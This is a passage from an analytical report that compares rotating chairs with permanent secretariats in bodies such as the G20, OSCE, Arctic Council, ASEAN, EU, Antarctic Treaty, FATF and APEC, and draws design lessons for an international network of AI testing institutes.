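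The number of meetings and the agenda changed just as abruptly. South Africa had chaired about 130 official meetings, 25 of them at ministerial level. For the American year, allAfrica's *Has the AU Successfully Taken Africa's G20 Baton From South Africa?* (2026) counts four ministerial meetings before the summit, while Mereja counts five. Much of South Africa's development agenda had carried over from the Indonesian, Indian and Brazilian presidencies. That programme ended when the United States took over and chose deregulation, energy supply and AI, which it called "super intelligence", as its themes.

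A shorter agenda can be reasonable, since 130 meetings is a lot for any government to prepare and attend, and every chair sets priorities. Shutting out a member is much more serious, because it lets the chair decide who belongs to the group. The official list for the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December leaves out South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The African Union will be the only African member present.

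Most of the harm fell on South Africa and other African countries that had hoped for progress on debt and cheaper borrowing. The American G20 presidency also had trouble getting results, and the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* lists the dispute with South Africa and objections from China among the barriers.

Much of the G20's work still continued. The finance ministers met and issued a statement that included a pledge to strengthen the group's scheme for restructuring poor countries' debts, although China withheld support from four paragraphs. In September the United States convened a wider meeting on Ebola, where donors promised $2.9 billion in cash and help in kind. A rich and determined chair can evidently organise a large emergency response without a secretariat. South Africa expects to return when Britain takes the chair for 2027, so rotation at least gives its exclusion a likely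 end date.

### The OSCE: one member can block the successor

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Its chair changes every January, and all members must agree on who comes next. Russia blocked Estonia's bid to chair in 2024. The members did not settle on a chair until about a month before the term began, when their foreign ministers chose Malta.

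Estonia lost its turn to chair the OSCE, and Malta, a country of roughly half a million people, took its place with a few weeks to prepare. An incoming chair usually spends the year before its term in the troika with the current and previous chairs, but Malta missed nearly all of that year.

The permanent side of the OSCE was just as vulnerable to deadlock, because members also appoint its leaders by consensus. In December 2023 they extended the terms of the secretary general and three other senior officials only until the following September. The four posts then stood empty for about three months. Members had also not agreed on a regular annual budget since the one for 2021. In the meantime, career staff kept the field missions and election observation going, and ambassadors kept meeting in Vienna.

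The succession has gone more smoothly since then. Finland, which the members had approved before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, chaired in 2025, and Switzerland holds the chair in 2026. But the consensus rule has not changed, and another dispute could cause the same trouble again.

The EU avoids this problem by fixing the order of its presidencies many years ahead, so nobody has to approve the next one. An AI network could do the same, or agree that the outgoing coordinator stays until a successor is in place. But the second rule would let a member that likes the current coordinator block every replacement.

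### The Arctic Council: members refuse to meet the chair

The Arctic Council brings together eight states and six organisations of Indigenous peoples, and deals mostly with science and the environment. Each state chairs the council for two years, and Russia's term began in May 2021. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven states announced that they were pausing participation in all council meetings. Work stopped even on projects in which Russia had little part. In June the seven restarted projects that did not involve Russia.

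The Arctic Council's permanent secretariat had operated in Norway since 2013, but its staff could not hold meetings that governments refused to attend. Researchers lost contact with colleagues in Russia, which has about half of the Arctic coastline. The Indigenous organisations, which had no part in the dispute, lost the main forum in which they sit alongside governments.

Norway took over the chair on schedule in May 2023. Later that year the members agreed to let the working groups make decisions in writing, and the groups resumed meeting online in 2024. Denmark has held the chair since May 2025. The rotation schedule probably helped, because it moved the chair to a country that all the others would deal with, without any member having to make a concession.

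A three-month pause would be disastrous in a system for warning about dangerous AI agents, though it is tolerable in a study of melting permafrost. The system's members would therefore need a second way to send alerts without going through the chair.

### ASEAN in 2012: a chair under suspicion

The chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) rotates each year among its members in alphabetical order. Cambodia, which received a great deal of aid and investment from China, held it in 2012. At the foreign ministers' meeting that July, the Philippines and Vietnam wanted the joint communiqué to mention their disputes with China in the South China Sea, including a stand-off at Scarborough Shoal. Cambodia refused, arguing that these were matters between individual countries. The ministers failed to issue a communiqué for the first time in ASEAN's 45 years.

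Critics accused Cambodia of doing China's bidding, while Cambodia blamed the countries that had insisted on the wording. Under the consensus rule, the Philippines and Vietnam had no way to make an unwilling chair accept the text they wanted. Because no communiqué was issued, the other members also lost its endorsement of a year of routine work unrelated to the South China Sea.

Indonesia's foreign minister repaired part of the damage by touring the region's capitals. Within about a week he secured all ten members' agreement to six general principles on the South China Sea, though these did not mention Scarborough Shoal. ASEAN's secretariat in Jakarta carried on as usual, and the leaders held their summit in November. Indonesia was a respected member but did not hold the chair, and no procedure provided for its intervention.

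### The case for taking turns

Defenders of rotation point first to shared ownership. In the EU, each state holds the presidency for six months whatever its size, and politicians from small and medium-sized countries told Tallberg that it was their most important source of power. Erkki Tuomioja, then Finland's foreign minister, said that "the Presidency is always number one". A country that cannot rely on its economy or population has more to gain from holding the presidency, though people who have held an office may exaggerate what they did with it.

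A small country can also be a better mediator. Slovenia had little heavy industry and an open energy market, so all sides accepted it as a mediator in a hard dispute over splitting up electricity companies. It brokered a compromise among the ministers in June 2008, although the European Parliament rejected the deal within two weeks. In May, Slovenia's foreign minister had flown to Vilnius with his Swedish and Polish colleagues to talk Lithuania out of blocking negotiations with Russia, and the members reached agreement on 26 May.

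New hosts also bring energy, because politicians work harder for an event that carries their country's name. According to Velasco and colleagues, the early AI summits won much of their high-level commitment because each host was free to shape the meeting. That freedom also lets the next host drop its predecessor's projects.

The evidence on skills is more mixed. Lange and Svetličič surveyed Slovenian officials after both of the country's presidencies. The share who stressed language skills fell from 95.5 per cent in 2008 to 58.1 per cent in 2021, which Lange and Svetličič read as a sign that officials now took such skills for granted. Slovenia also relied less on seconded and foreign experts the second time. But the share who saw poor cooperation within ministries as a problem rose from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. The government had changed in 2020, in the middle of the preparations, and many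 officials with experience of the first presidency could have left in the thirteen years between the two.

The argument about skills applies to AI testing, where few governments have much experience and an institute could learn a lot from a year as coordinator. Incident response is a bad place to learn because a beginner's mistakes harm other countries.

### What case histories cannot show

EU members held 104 six-month presidencies from 1958 to the end of 2009, and hardly anyone outside Brussels remembers more than a few. A routine term leaves little to write about. When Slovenia's term ended in June 2008, DW's *Passing the Baton* (2008) quoted an analyst at a Brussels think tank who said the country had shown that "things wouldn't go disastrously wrong", and that this was the best one could have asked for. ASEAN ministers had issued a communiqué every year until 2012, when they did not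 issue one. A collection of famous breakdowns therefore makes rotation look more dangerous than it is, and it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

Scholars also select their cases, sometimes for good reasons. For his book on the EU presidency, Tallberg picked six negotiations from 1999 to 2002 in which the country in the chair held a position at one end of the range of views, because the chair's influence is easier to trace in such cases. The method suits his aim of showing that chairs can steer outcomes, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do so in ordinary business, where many chairs have no strong view.

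Causes are hard to separate too. Russia had also chaired the Arctic Council from 2004 to 2006 without any such crisis, so the war explains the 2022 pause better than rotation does. The OSCE, the Arctic Council and ASEAN all had permanent secretariats when their troubles came. Their staff kept routine work going but could not make governments meet or agree. These cases do not show that a permanent office would have prevented the breakdowns, or that it was useless, because nobody saw how the same crisis would have unfolded without one.

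There is also no agreed measure of success. Häge complains that studies of individual presidencies define success differently and use frameworks that can't be compared. The French government measured its 2008 presidency by a single indicator, participants' satisfaction with the arrangements. The presidency scored 4.3 out of 5 overall across about 4,000 questionnaires, with 4.9 for the welcome and 4.4 for the food. The auditors pointed out that these scores did not measure what the meetings had achieved.

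Most of these histories are also about diplomats negotiating texts. The chair of a negotiation can recover from a slow start by holding another meeting, and a late communiqué seldom does harm. The records contain almost nothing on how a rotating chair would manage a shared archive of test results, or how quickly it would pass on a warning received outside working hours.

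## Bodies that moved from rotation towards permanence

A few groups have given up some of their rotation, which makes it possible to compare the same members under both designs. The EU did this on the largest scale in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty brought in permanent chairs for most foreign policy meetings. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty hired a secretariat after four decades without one. Two economic bodies made smaller changes, one to its president's term and the other to how it chose its chief official.

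### What the Lisbon Treaty changed

The treaty took most foreign policy meetings away from the rotating presidency. The High Representative, the EU's senior diplomat, now chairs the foreign ministers' meetings and serves a five-year term. Ambassadors prepare the ministers' work in the Political and Security Committee. Officials of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, chair that committee and many of the specialist groups below it. The rotating presidency still chairs most other Council meetings and some groups that deal with external relations.

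In *The Role of EEAS Chairs in Council Negotiations*, Juncos and Pomorska (2024) quote a diplomat who pointed out that the treaty did not require permanent chairs at the lower levels. Governments added them to make policy more coherent. The High Representative also gained the right to propose foreign policy, according to The Loop's *What do the Polish and Hungarian EU presidencies reveal*. The new chairs therefore had a policy to promote as well as a permanent seat, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of permanence.

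### Forty interviews about the new chairs

Juncos and Pomorska call the reform "the closest thing to a social experiment" in replacing a rotating chair. Between 2017 and 2019 they interviewed 40 national diplomats and EEAS chairs for about an hour each, mostly in Brussels. The diplomats came from large and small countries and from groups covering different regions and subjects. Both coded the transcripts by hand, checked each other's coding and compared the results with official documents and earlier studies.

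They accept that no chair is fully neutral, since even a fair one wants the talks to end in agreement. Their interest is in impartiality, and they borrow a distinction between three ways of falling short of it from the political scientist Ole Elgström:

- relational partiality: the chair has close ties to one of the parties
- procedural partiality: the chair favours some parties in the way it runs the talks
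- outcome partiality: the final deal seems unfair to some of them

EEAS chairs ought to do well on the first of these because they represent no member state, whereas a rotating chair always belongs to one of the parties. But many diplomats thought the chairs spoke for the EEAS, which had its own agenda, and under the service's guidelines, chairs were to help plan its policy initiatives. Most chairs were also on loan from national diplomatic services for five years, renewable once. One said that the EEAS paid the salary but the contract and the career were with a national government.

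Most complaints about procedure were about access to information. Some diplomats said large members, and members with embassies in the country under discussion, learned things the others did not. One diplomat thought the EEAS was holding back information on the talks it was mediating between Serbia and Kosovo to protect its own role. Unequal access affected small countries most because they had fewer sources of their own.

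The evidence of biased outcomes was much weaker. One diplomat said the chairs had not biased outcomes, because members would have refused to approve the papers if they had. Juncos and Pomorska leave the question open.

In Juncos and Pomorska's account, being outsiders hurt the chairs most. Members had tolerated a presidency that pushed its own priorities because each expected to hold the position one day, much as Tallberg's theory predicts. They did not extend this tolerance to the EEAS. Interviewees remembered the presidency as "one of us" and described the EEAS as one more foreign ministry competing with their own. One said that debates had become "more brutal towards the chair". Juncos and Pomorska conclude that the loss of trust made it harder for chairs to broker compromises, even though many chairs had once been national diplomats in the same meetings.

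### Organisation, continuity and learning

Members also complained about how the permanent chairs organised meetings. Papers should go out a week before a meeting, but in the early years of the EEAS they often arrived late, and diplomats did not always trust the information in them. Complaints about last-minute changes to the agenda continued under the second High Representative, Federica Mogherini, when the service was no longer new. The Council's own secretariat still did much of the organising and did not always work smoothly with the EEAS, a separate institution, which may partly explain these problems.

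Continuity improved in one respect, because an EEAS chair could pursue an aim and keep policy consistent for years, while a presidency had six months. But presidencies had tried to finish as many files as possible before their term ended, and some of that urgency disappeared. Permanent posts also did not guarantee a common way of working. One EEAS chair said that the chairs coordinated little or not at all and that each had a different idea of what the job involved.

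Members also lost a way to learn how the system worked. Officials from a country that held the presidency gained this knowledge and spread it through their ministry. One diplomat thought this had especially helped small and medium-sized countries. If a permanent office took over all coordination of AI testing, the institutes would need another way to train people, perhaps by having smaller institutes lend staff to the office.

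### Other explanations for the trouble

EU foreign policy was difficult in the 2010s for reasons unrelated to who chaired the meetings. Member states decide it by unanimity, so a single government can block a common position. Cyprus held up sanctions against Belarus in 2020, and Hungary blocked a statement on Hong Kong in 2021. Juncos and Pomorska acknowledge that the rise of populist parties made negotiations harder at every level. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) attributes the High Representative's weakness partly to a run of crises that shifted decisions from foreign ministers to heads of government.

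Unanimity alone cannot explain the change, because members had the same veto before 2009. It may have made the change more damaging, though, because a chair that has to persuade every member loses more when members stop trusting it. The political explanation is stronger, but its timing fits only part of the evidence. Two 2013 studies cited by Juncos and Pomorska had already reported late papers and a weaker sense of ownership or warned about trust, and the best-known vetoes came after the interviews had ended.

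The interviews also have weaknesses. Diplomats were comparing the chairs of 2017 to 2019 with a system that had ended eight to ten years earlier, and many had probably never worked under it. Those who had may have forgotten the faults that led governments to abolish it. National diplomats also had a reason to resent a service that was taking over some of their work. The paper quotes individuals without counting how many held each view, and it does not compare the number or speed of agreements before and after the change.

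The meetings that kept the rotating presidency offer a partial check, since they took place in the same political decade. One interviewee made this comparison and said that members trusted the presidency's chairs as honest brokers, while EEAS chairs pushed their own agenda. But the groups that kept the rotating presidency deal with other subjects, many of which members can settle by majority vote. On balance, the new chairs probably lost some of the trust that rotating chairs had enjoyed. It is much less certain whether the EU reached fewer or worse agreements as a result.

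Members also probably didn't dislike permanence itself. One EEAS chair said that the service is "really neutral" in the EU's delegations abroad, where it coordinates the members' embassies, in contrast to the meetings in Brussels. The main difference seems to be that the service had a position to defend in Brussels. The Lisbon Treaty also created a long-term president for the European Council, the meetings of heads of government. Before António Costa took that job, the Carnegie Endowment expected him to suit it, partly because he had sat in those meetings since 2015 and his colleagues liked him. This was a forecast, but it suggests that a long-term chair can be an insider.

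An AI secretariat that kept the test files and sent every member the same papers on the same day would be in much the same position as the EU's delegations. If it also argued for its own view on, say, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, it could expect the same treatment as the EEAS chairs.

### Antarctica: forty years without an office

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 deliberately created no permanent institutions. From 1961 the countries with substantial research programmes on the continent, known as consultative parties, met every two years, and from 1994 every year. They took turns as host in alphabetical order, and the host prepared the documents, arranged translation and kept the records. The quality of the records depended on who was hosting. Information often reached members late, and it was hard to follow how a policy had developed from one meeting to the next.

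Britain proposed a secretariat during the original Antarctic Treaty negotiations, and at the first meeting in 1961 South Africa suggested a small office. In 1959, Argentina, Australia and Chile were wary of anything that resembled an international organisation because they feared it might weaken their claims to Antarctic territory. Most members came to support a secretariat in the 1980s, as China, India and Brazil joined and disputes over mining took up more time. A 1991 protocol on environmental protection then added a lot of work. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty secretariat closer to reality* describes an urgent need for help with an increasingly complex agenda and a flood of working papers.

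Antarctic Treaty members agreed in 1992 that they needed a secretariat, but they could not agree where to put it. Argentina, which had opposed the idea as late as 1991, now offered Buenos Aires. Britain, whose territorial claim overlaps with Argentina's, resisted until 2001. Members adopted the founding measure in Madrid on 20 June 2003, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Establishment of the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat*. The office opened on 1 September 2004, twelve years after the agreement in principle, and the dispute over location took up most of that time. AI institutes might have a similar argument, because the countries best equipped to host a secretariat are also the ones whose influence the others worry about.

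The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Measure 1 (2003)* gives a modest official reason for the change, which is that the meeting and its environmental committee need help to perform their functions. It makes the secretariat subordinate to the meeting. The secretariat may not interpret the treaty, check whether members comply or attend other organisations' conferences on the members' behalf without permission. Countries still take turns hosting the meeting, so the arrangement is a hybrid whose permanent part is rather weak.

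Even so, the office has put the reports of every meeting since 1961 into one searchable archive, introduced standard templates and timetables for papers, and run a shared system for exchanging information between meetings. Rotating hosts had not managed this in forty years. The office also coordinates translation into the treaty's four official languages. Small delegations have gained the most, because they could not keep full records themselves. Some of this would have happened anyway, because online archives became cheap in the same years. But someone still had to collect and index four decades of paper, and no host had enough reason to do that in its single year.

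The secretariat has not made political agreement any easier. In recent years, members have failed to agree on consultative status for Canada or Belarus, or on special protection for emperor penguins. The secretariat has kept to administration for more than twenty years and has not become the independent power that some governments feared.

The secretariat's one planned role in emergencies is set out in an annex to the environmental protocol, which has not entered into force. The secretariat would run a fund that repays countries for cleaning up after an operator, such as a tour company, that causes an accident and fails to respond. The arrangement would be worth copying for AI incidents, where one country may have to pay to contain agents that a company in another country released.

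### The Financial Action Task Force: a longer presidency

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and examines how well countries apply them. Its presidency used to last one year. The American term, for instance, ran from July 2018 to June 2019, according to the OECD's *Financial Action Task Force*. Ministers extended the term to two years on 12 April 2019, in FATF's *Mandate* (2019).

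They said a longer presidency would raise the body's "profile and visibility on the global stage" and so encourage countries to apply its standards. They may also have wanted continuity, but they did not say so. On the same day, they made the mandate open-ended, noting that FATF was no longer a temporary forum, and FATF (2019) announced a new funding model. Members had been working on these changes since October 2018, when they agreed to strengthen the body's governance.

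The mandate limits the risks of a longer term. A president cannot serve twice and owes no duty to any authority except FATF. Members choose the vice-president in years when they are not choosing a president, so the two posts should not change hands at the same time. An AI network could stagger its appointments in the same way at no cost.

Because FATF already had a permanent secretariat, the reform concerned only the chair and is a poor test of whether a group needs permanent staff. The effect of the chair's longer term is also hard to see in FATF's later record. O'Donoghue (2024) reports that ministers promised more funding in April 2024 to help close gaps in how countries apply the standards, so five years after the reform they still thought FATF needed more money.

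The AI institutes may learn more from FATF's legal form than from its longer presidency. FATF's mandate creates no legal rights or obligations, but it still has full-time staff because the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, provides and houses its secretariat. The AI network could probably have full-time staff too, without a treaty, if it found a willing host.

### APEC: a director who stays

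Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies that promotes trade. A different member hosts it each year, and until 2009 the host also supplied the executive director of its secretariat in Singapore. The deputy director came from the next year's host and normally took over when the year ended. This gave directors a year of training, but the secretariat had a new head every January.

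The directors for 2007 and 2008 argued for the change in the introduction to APEC's *Outcomes & Outlook* (2008). They wrote that APEC had grown from 12 members to 21 and needed a stronger institutional base, sounder financial management and "greater continuity in management direction". Of the three later reforms, APEC's is the only one whose official justification explicitly mentions continuity.

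APEC ministers (2007) agreed in Sydney that it was time to consider a director with a fixed term. In Lima in November 2008, they endorsed the proposal and asked officials to complete the selection during 2009 (APEC, 2008). Muhamad Noor Yacob of Malaysia began a three-year term in 2010. He was also the first director chosen through an open selection process, according to APEC's 2010 profile of him.

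The change greatly reduced turnover. The director in 2009 was APEC's seventeenth. In the 17 years since, there have been only four: Noor, Alan Bollard of New Zealand, Rebecca Sta Maria of Malaysia, and Eduardo Pedrosa, who has held the post since 2025. The number is low because Bollard and Sta Maria each served two terms. Their reappointments suggest that members were satisfied, or at least not dissatisfied enough to replace them. Because directors could now seek a second term, members also had influence over them that they had lacked under rotation.

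The effect of the fixed term is hard to isolate even here. The APEC Secretariat (2007) reported that it had appointed its first chief operating officer that April, hired a professional head of IT and set up a unit to manage projects. Ministers also raised members' contributions by 30 per cent from 2009, the first budget increase since 1998, and created a research unit with voluntary funding. A secretariat with more money and better managers would probably have improved under annual directors too.

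APEC changed only the head of the secretariat. The chair still rotates with the host, which chooses the year's themes. The same introduction that called for continuity also praised APEC's flexibility in changing its agenda from year to year, so members evidently saw no contradiction in wanting both.

### Why reform and trouble arrive together

Groups seldom redesign themselves when all is going well, which distorts any comparison of their performance before and after the change. For example, a group's papers might be ten days late on average, but five in some years and fifteen in others. After two years at fifteen, the members might lose patience and hire a secretariat. Delays would probably have fallen towards ten the next year anyway, but the secretariat would get credit for the improvement.

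Simple comparisons could also make these reforms look worse than they were, rather than better. If the workload doubles after a reform and papers are still ten days late, the secretariat seems to have achieved nothing, even though the papers might have been twenty days late without it. Antarctic business was growing before the secretariat opened, and APEC had nearly doubled its membership. The EEAS chairs took over shortly before some of the EU's hardest years in foreign policy.

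A further problem is that all four groups managed to agree on the reform. Members that can agree to fund a common office, or to give up their turn in the chair, probably trust one another more than members that cannot. Groups such as the G20, which still has no secretariat, might not get the same benefit from an imposed one.

Reforms are most informative when one can trace a result to a particular task. Nobody maintained a complete Antarctic archive before 2004, and now a named office does. APEC's directors now stay for at least three years instead of one. It is much harder to connect a new chair with the quality of negotiations, which also depends on governments' other disputes. An AI network that wanted better evidence could start recording now how late its papers are and how long each member takes to answer a test alert, so that it could compare results if it ever changed its design.

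### Staff, budgets and who pays

All three of the later reformers run small secretariats by the standards of international organisations, and they fund them in different ways.

| Body | Staff | Budget | How members share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 10, including the executive secretary and a deputy | Almost constant since 2011 | Half in equal shares, half according to each member's activity in Antarctica and ability to pay |
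| FATF | An executive secretary and staff, through the OECD | Approved by the full membership | An equal base fee, plus an amount on the OECD's scale, which reflects the size of each economy |
| APEC | 53 in 2007, of whom members seconded 24 | Contributions of $3.9 million in 2007, rising to $5 million from 2009 | Annual contributions, plus voluntary funds and seconded staff |

A secretariat's budget can be much lower than its real cost. According to a leaked American embassy cable in Scoop's *Apec Secretariat Staffing, Employment, and Budget Data*, APEC's director, deputy and 22 programme directors in 2007 were all on loan from their governments, which paid their salaries and housing. If each cost $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the 24 would have added $3.6 million to the budget, nearly as much as all members' contributions combined. Secondment is an easy way to start an office without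 asking finance ministries for new money. But as the EEAS chairs found, colleagues may be unsure where a seconded official's loyalties lie.

Permanent offices also tend to stay at their first budget. Contributions to the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat have not risen in nominal terms since 2014, and it has added only one post since 2006, although its tasks have grown. In 2025 several members worried about charging working group chairs' expenses to its already tight budget. APEC still puts its members' contributions at $5 million, the figure ministers set for 2009. A budget that outlasts each chair helps continuity, but members can let inflation erode it without voting to cut it.

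These sums are small next to the cost of testing AI. APEC's contributions come to less than a tenth of the British AI institute's £66 million budget. A secretariat of that size could keep records, circulate papers and perhaps staff a duty desk, but members would still have to supply the computing power and specialists for evaluations.

How members split the cost matters more when they are very unequal in size. Suppose ten institutes set up an office that costs $2 million a year, and the largest member has 45 per cent of their combined economy while the smallest has half of one per cent. Equal shares would cost each of them $200,000. If they paid purely by size, the smallest would pay $10,000 and the largest $900,000, and the office would lose 45 per cent of its income if the largest left. If they split half the cost equally and half by size, roughly as in the Antarctic system, the smallest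 would pay $105,000 and the largest $550,000. Losing the largest member would then cut the office's income by 27.5 per cent, which would be painful but probably survivable.

The smallest member might object to paying $105,000, ten times what it would owe by size alone, but rotation would cost it more. If each member in turn did the same $2 million of work at its own expense, every member would pay $2 million once a decade, an average of $200,000 a year. Rotation without a common budget is therefore an equal split in which each member pays ten years' contributions in a single year.

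## Statistical studies of chairs and secretariats

Statistical studies cover routine cases as well as famous ones, so they can show more than case histories about how often chairs get their way and whether permanent staff help. Nearly all the research on chairs uses data from the EU Council, whose chair has changed often enough for statistical comparison. The research on staff compares many organisations, some founded in the nineteenth century.

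### Measuring a chair's influence

Studies of bargaining in the Council mostly use a dataset called Decision-Making in the European Union, which covers 66 controversial legislative proposals from around 1999 and 2000. For each disputed issue, experts placed every government on a scale, with the most extreme positions at 0 and 100. They also scored how much each government cared about the issue. The dataset records where the final law fell on the same scale.

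The distance between a state and the law is the difference between those two numbers. A small distance doesn't prove influence, because the state may have wanted what most others wanted. Researchers therefore estimate what law ordinary bargaining would have produced, and check whether the actual law is closer to the chair's position than that estimate is.

Suppose three governments must decide how many days factories should keep accident records. No rule exists yet, so the starting point is zero days.

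| Government | Days it wants | Votes | Importance (0–100) | Weight (votes × importance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 45 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| C, in the chair | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

If the three compromise, the predicted law is the weighted average: (30 × 100 + 45 × 100 + 100 × 50) / 250 = 50 days. If the final law sets 55 days, C is 45 days away from it instead of the predicted 50, so C did slightly better than expected. The real studies use an index of voting power instead of the vote count.

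Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, adds a second benchmark for hard bargaining. If all three governments must agree, A, the least eager for a new rule, can hold out for its own 30 days. C, which held the chair, gained 25 days relative to that prediction. But B, which did not hold the chair, also ended up closer to the law than predicted, 10 days away instead of 15. One chair's gain therefore proves little, and researchers have to compare how often states gain in and out of the chair. They also have to allow for luck, since C may have gained its extra days because the European Parliament wanted the same thing.

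### An advantage at the last stage

Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues (2007), in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making*, used the weighted average as their benchmark and tested whether accounting for the chair improved the prediction. Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, measured the distance between each state and the final law directly, adjusting for states with extreme positions. Both found that outcomes favoured the state in the chair when the Council adopted the law. Schalk and colleagues found this advantage only in the final stages.

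Warntjen used the same data but objected to averaging distances across issues. In the negotiations on the Socrates education programme, one scale ran from no funding to €2.5 billion, and another from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area". Both were 100 points long, but it makes little sense to treat them as equal. He therefore recorded only whether each state did better than predicted, on 94 issues with up to 15 governments each. The table gives his estimates of how often that happens.

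| Benchmark | Commission supports the state? | Not in the chair | In the chair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the chair when a law is signed raises the chance of a gain by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points, about as much as having the Commission's support. That is a large effect, but it measures how often chairs gain, not how much, so a gain of one point counts the same as a gain of fifty. The estimate also depends on fewer cases than the sample size suggests. Each issue has only one chair when the law is signed, so at most 94 of more than a thousand observations show a chair at that stage, and several of those can come from the same law.

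Control of the draft does not easily explain this effect, because it should also help chairs when ministers reach their first political agreement, and Warntjen found no benefit at that stage. He suggests that chairs benefit from private information and time pressure late in the talks, or that they influence the timing of the Council's decisions more than their content.

Häge's 2019 review develops this second possibility into a serious objection. Suppose a chair has no influence over content and has ten laws ready for signature, five of which it likes. If it signs those five and leaves the rest to its successor, it will appear in the data to get its way every time. Real chairs have delayed laws in this way. In 1999 Germany put off adopting a directive on scrapped cars and used the delay to gather a blocking minority, and in 1992 Britain stalled a directive on working hours. The objection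 may also explain why the studies based on this dataset all find an advantage for the chair, while most case studies find that chairs have limited influence on content.

Budget studies are probably less exposed to it, because money has to be divided on a fairly fixed calendar. Häge reports that Aksoy (2010) found larger financial transfers to states that held the chair during budget talks, and that Carnegie and Marinov (2017) found chairs steering more development aid to their former colonies. Häge finds this puzzling, since other governments could see where the money went and overrule the chair. On balance, chairs probably have some influence on outcomes, though less than Warntjen's table implies. One later study suggests that this influence may have shrunk since the EU's enlargement in 2004.

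### Control of the timetable

The evidence that chairs decide what a group spends its time on is broader. For *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, Häge (2017) obtained the Council's meeting records from 1995 to 2014, almost 79,000 entries, and selected those for the working parties where officials go through the details of legislation. He sorted them into 17 policy areas and calculated each area's share of meeting time in every month except August.

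Working parties ask for more meeting rooms and interpreters than the Council has, and one official from the presiding country decides who gets them, so the chair can favour some working parties over others. To see how much this mattered, Häge removed long-term trends and split the remaining variation into a part that coincided with changes of presidency, a seasonal part, and random fluctuation. If chairs only reacted to events, changes of presidency should account for almost none of the variation.

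Changes of presidency accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in research policy, 29 per cent in both telecommunications and development, and at least 10 per cent in most other areas. The typical deviation in research was 31 per cent of its average share, so an area that normally received 4 per cent of meeting time would get about 2.8 per cent under one chair and 5.2 per cent under another.

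Häge calls his method a "hoop test", meaning that a failure would have ruled the theory out but a pass only shows that it could be true. He had no reliable measure of what each government wanted, so he could not distinguish the chair's influence from that of an outside event that happened to last six months. Other research partly fills this gap. In a case study of workplace safety laws across 12 presidencies, Warntjen found that chairs who cared about the subject scheduled more meetings on it.

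The exception is environmental policy, where changes of presidency explained none of the variation. Häge points out that a single working party handles most of the subject and meets every week by convention. But an earlier study by Warntjen, covering 1984 to 2003, found that governments that cared more about the environment adopted a larger share of the pending environmental laws during their terms. A fixed meeting schedule seems to reserve time for a subject without guaranteeing that the chair will use it to get laws adopted.

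EU governments mostly accept this kind of power. The Council's handbook tells chairs to be neutral in negotiations but allows them to set priorities. Governments that disagree with the chair also know that a subject it blocks can return in six months. In an AI network with one-year terms, a subject the chair dislikes could wait twice as long.

### Whether planning together restored continuity

Häge's results show that priorities change with the chair, but not whether these changes slow the work down. In *The Elusive Goal of Continuity?*, Warntjen (2013) used interviews with practitioners to compare the Council's legislative work before and after the Lisbon Treaty, which kept the rotating chair for most meetings. He concluded that the new arrangement still fell short on continuity. The study helps explain how continuity is lost, but it does not estimate how much time the Council loses when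 the chair changes.

Warntjen's shorter article, *The rotating Council presidency hinders legislative continuity in the Council* (2013), describes how rotation disrupts lawmaking. A new chair may try a different strategy for building a majority, but by then information is out of date and earlier compromises have faded. Some governments also delay laws that are controversial at home while they hold the chair, because their national press pays more attention to the EU during that time. Warntjen doubts that joint programmes help much, since they are broad and may be out of date before a term begins.

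Van Gruisen (2019), in *The Trio Presidency and the Efficiency of Council Decision-Making*, studied 1,927 proposals introduced between 2000 and 2012. In January 2007, the Council's chairs began working in groups of three with shared 18-month programmes. After that date, a proposal still under discussion was about 50 per cent more likely to reach a first agreement at any given moment, or 38 per cent with more controls. Political disagreement between governments had slowed decisions before 2007, but this effect almost disappeared afterwards. Van Gruisen thinks the three chairs had already settled many of the disputes while writing the agenda.

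A separate analysis of monthly averages also suggests that decisions became faster, but the evidence is much weaker. The estimated reduction is about a sixth, or two and a half months on a process that averages about 15. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it isn't significant in a simpler version of the regression. The analysis has no comparison Council without joint agendas, so it can't separate their effect from other changes in January 2007, when Germany took over the chair and Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU. Governments had also been writing joint programmes since 2002, so the analysis compares two forms of shared planning and provides little evidence about a group that has never planned together.

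Van Gruisen and Warntjen can both be partly right, because chairs might settle disputes faster and still change priorities every six months. The evidence for joint agendas is fragile, but they take so little effort that an AI network would not need much evidence to try one. Such a network would also have fewer handovers to manage. A law that takes 15 months spans two or three changes of a six-month chair. The Network's first full guidance took about seven months, and a seven-month project that starts on a random date has a 58 per cent chance of spanning one change of a 12-month chair.

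### Secretariats, survival and zombies

The broadest evidence on permanent staff comes from Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. They used survival analysis, as van Gruisen did for laws, to study which of 150 international organisations died between 1815 and 2014. They found that secretariat size was the only significant variable explaining which ones died, and argue that large bureaucracies are good at coping with outside pressure.

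The "only significant variable" result doesn't show that nothing else matters, because a study of 150 organisations can miss effects that are real but moderate. Size doesn't guarantee survival either. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that major organisations die at much lower rates than minor ones, but still counted 21 major ones that had died since 1815. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, emphasises outside shocks. Size and shocks are reasonably compatible explanations, since a shock may kill an organisation with three staff but not one with three hundred.

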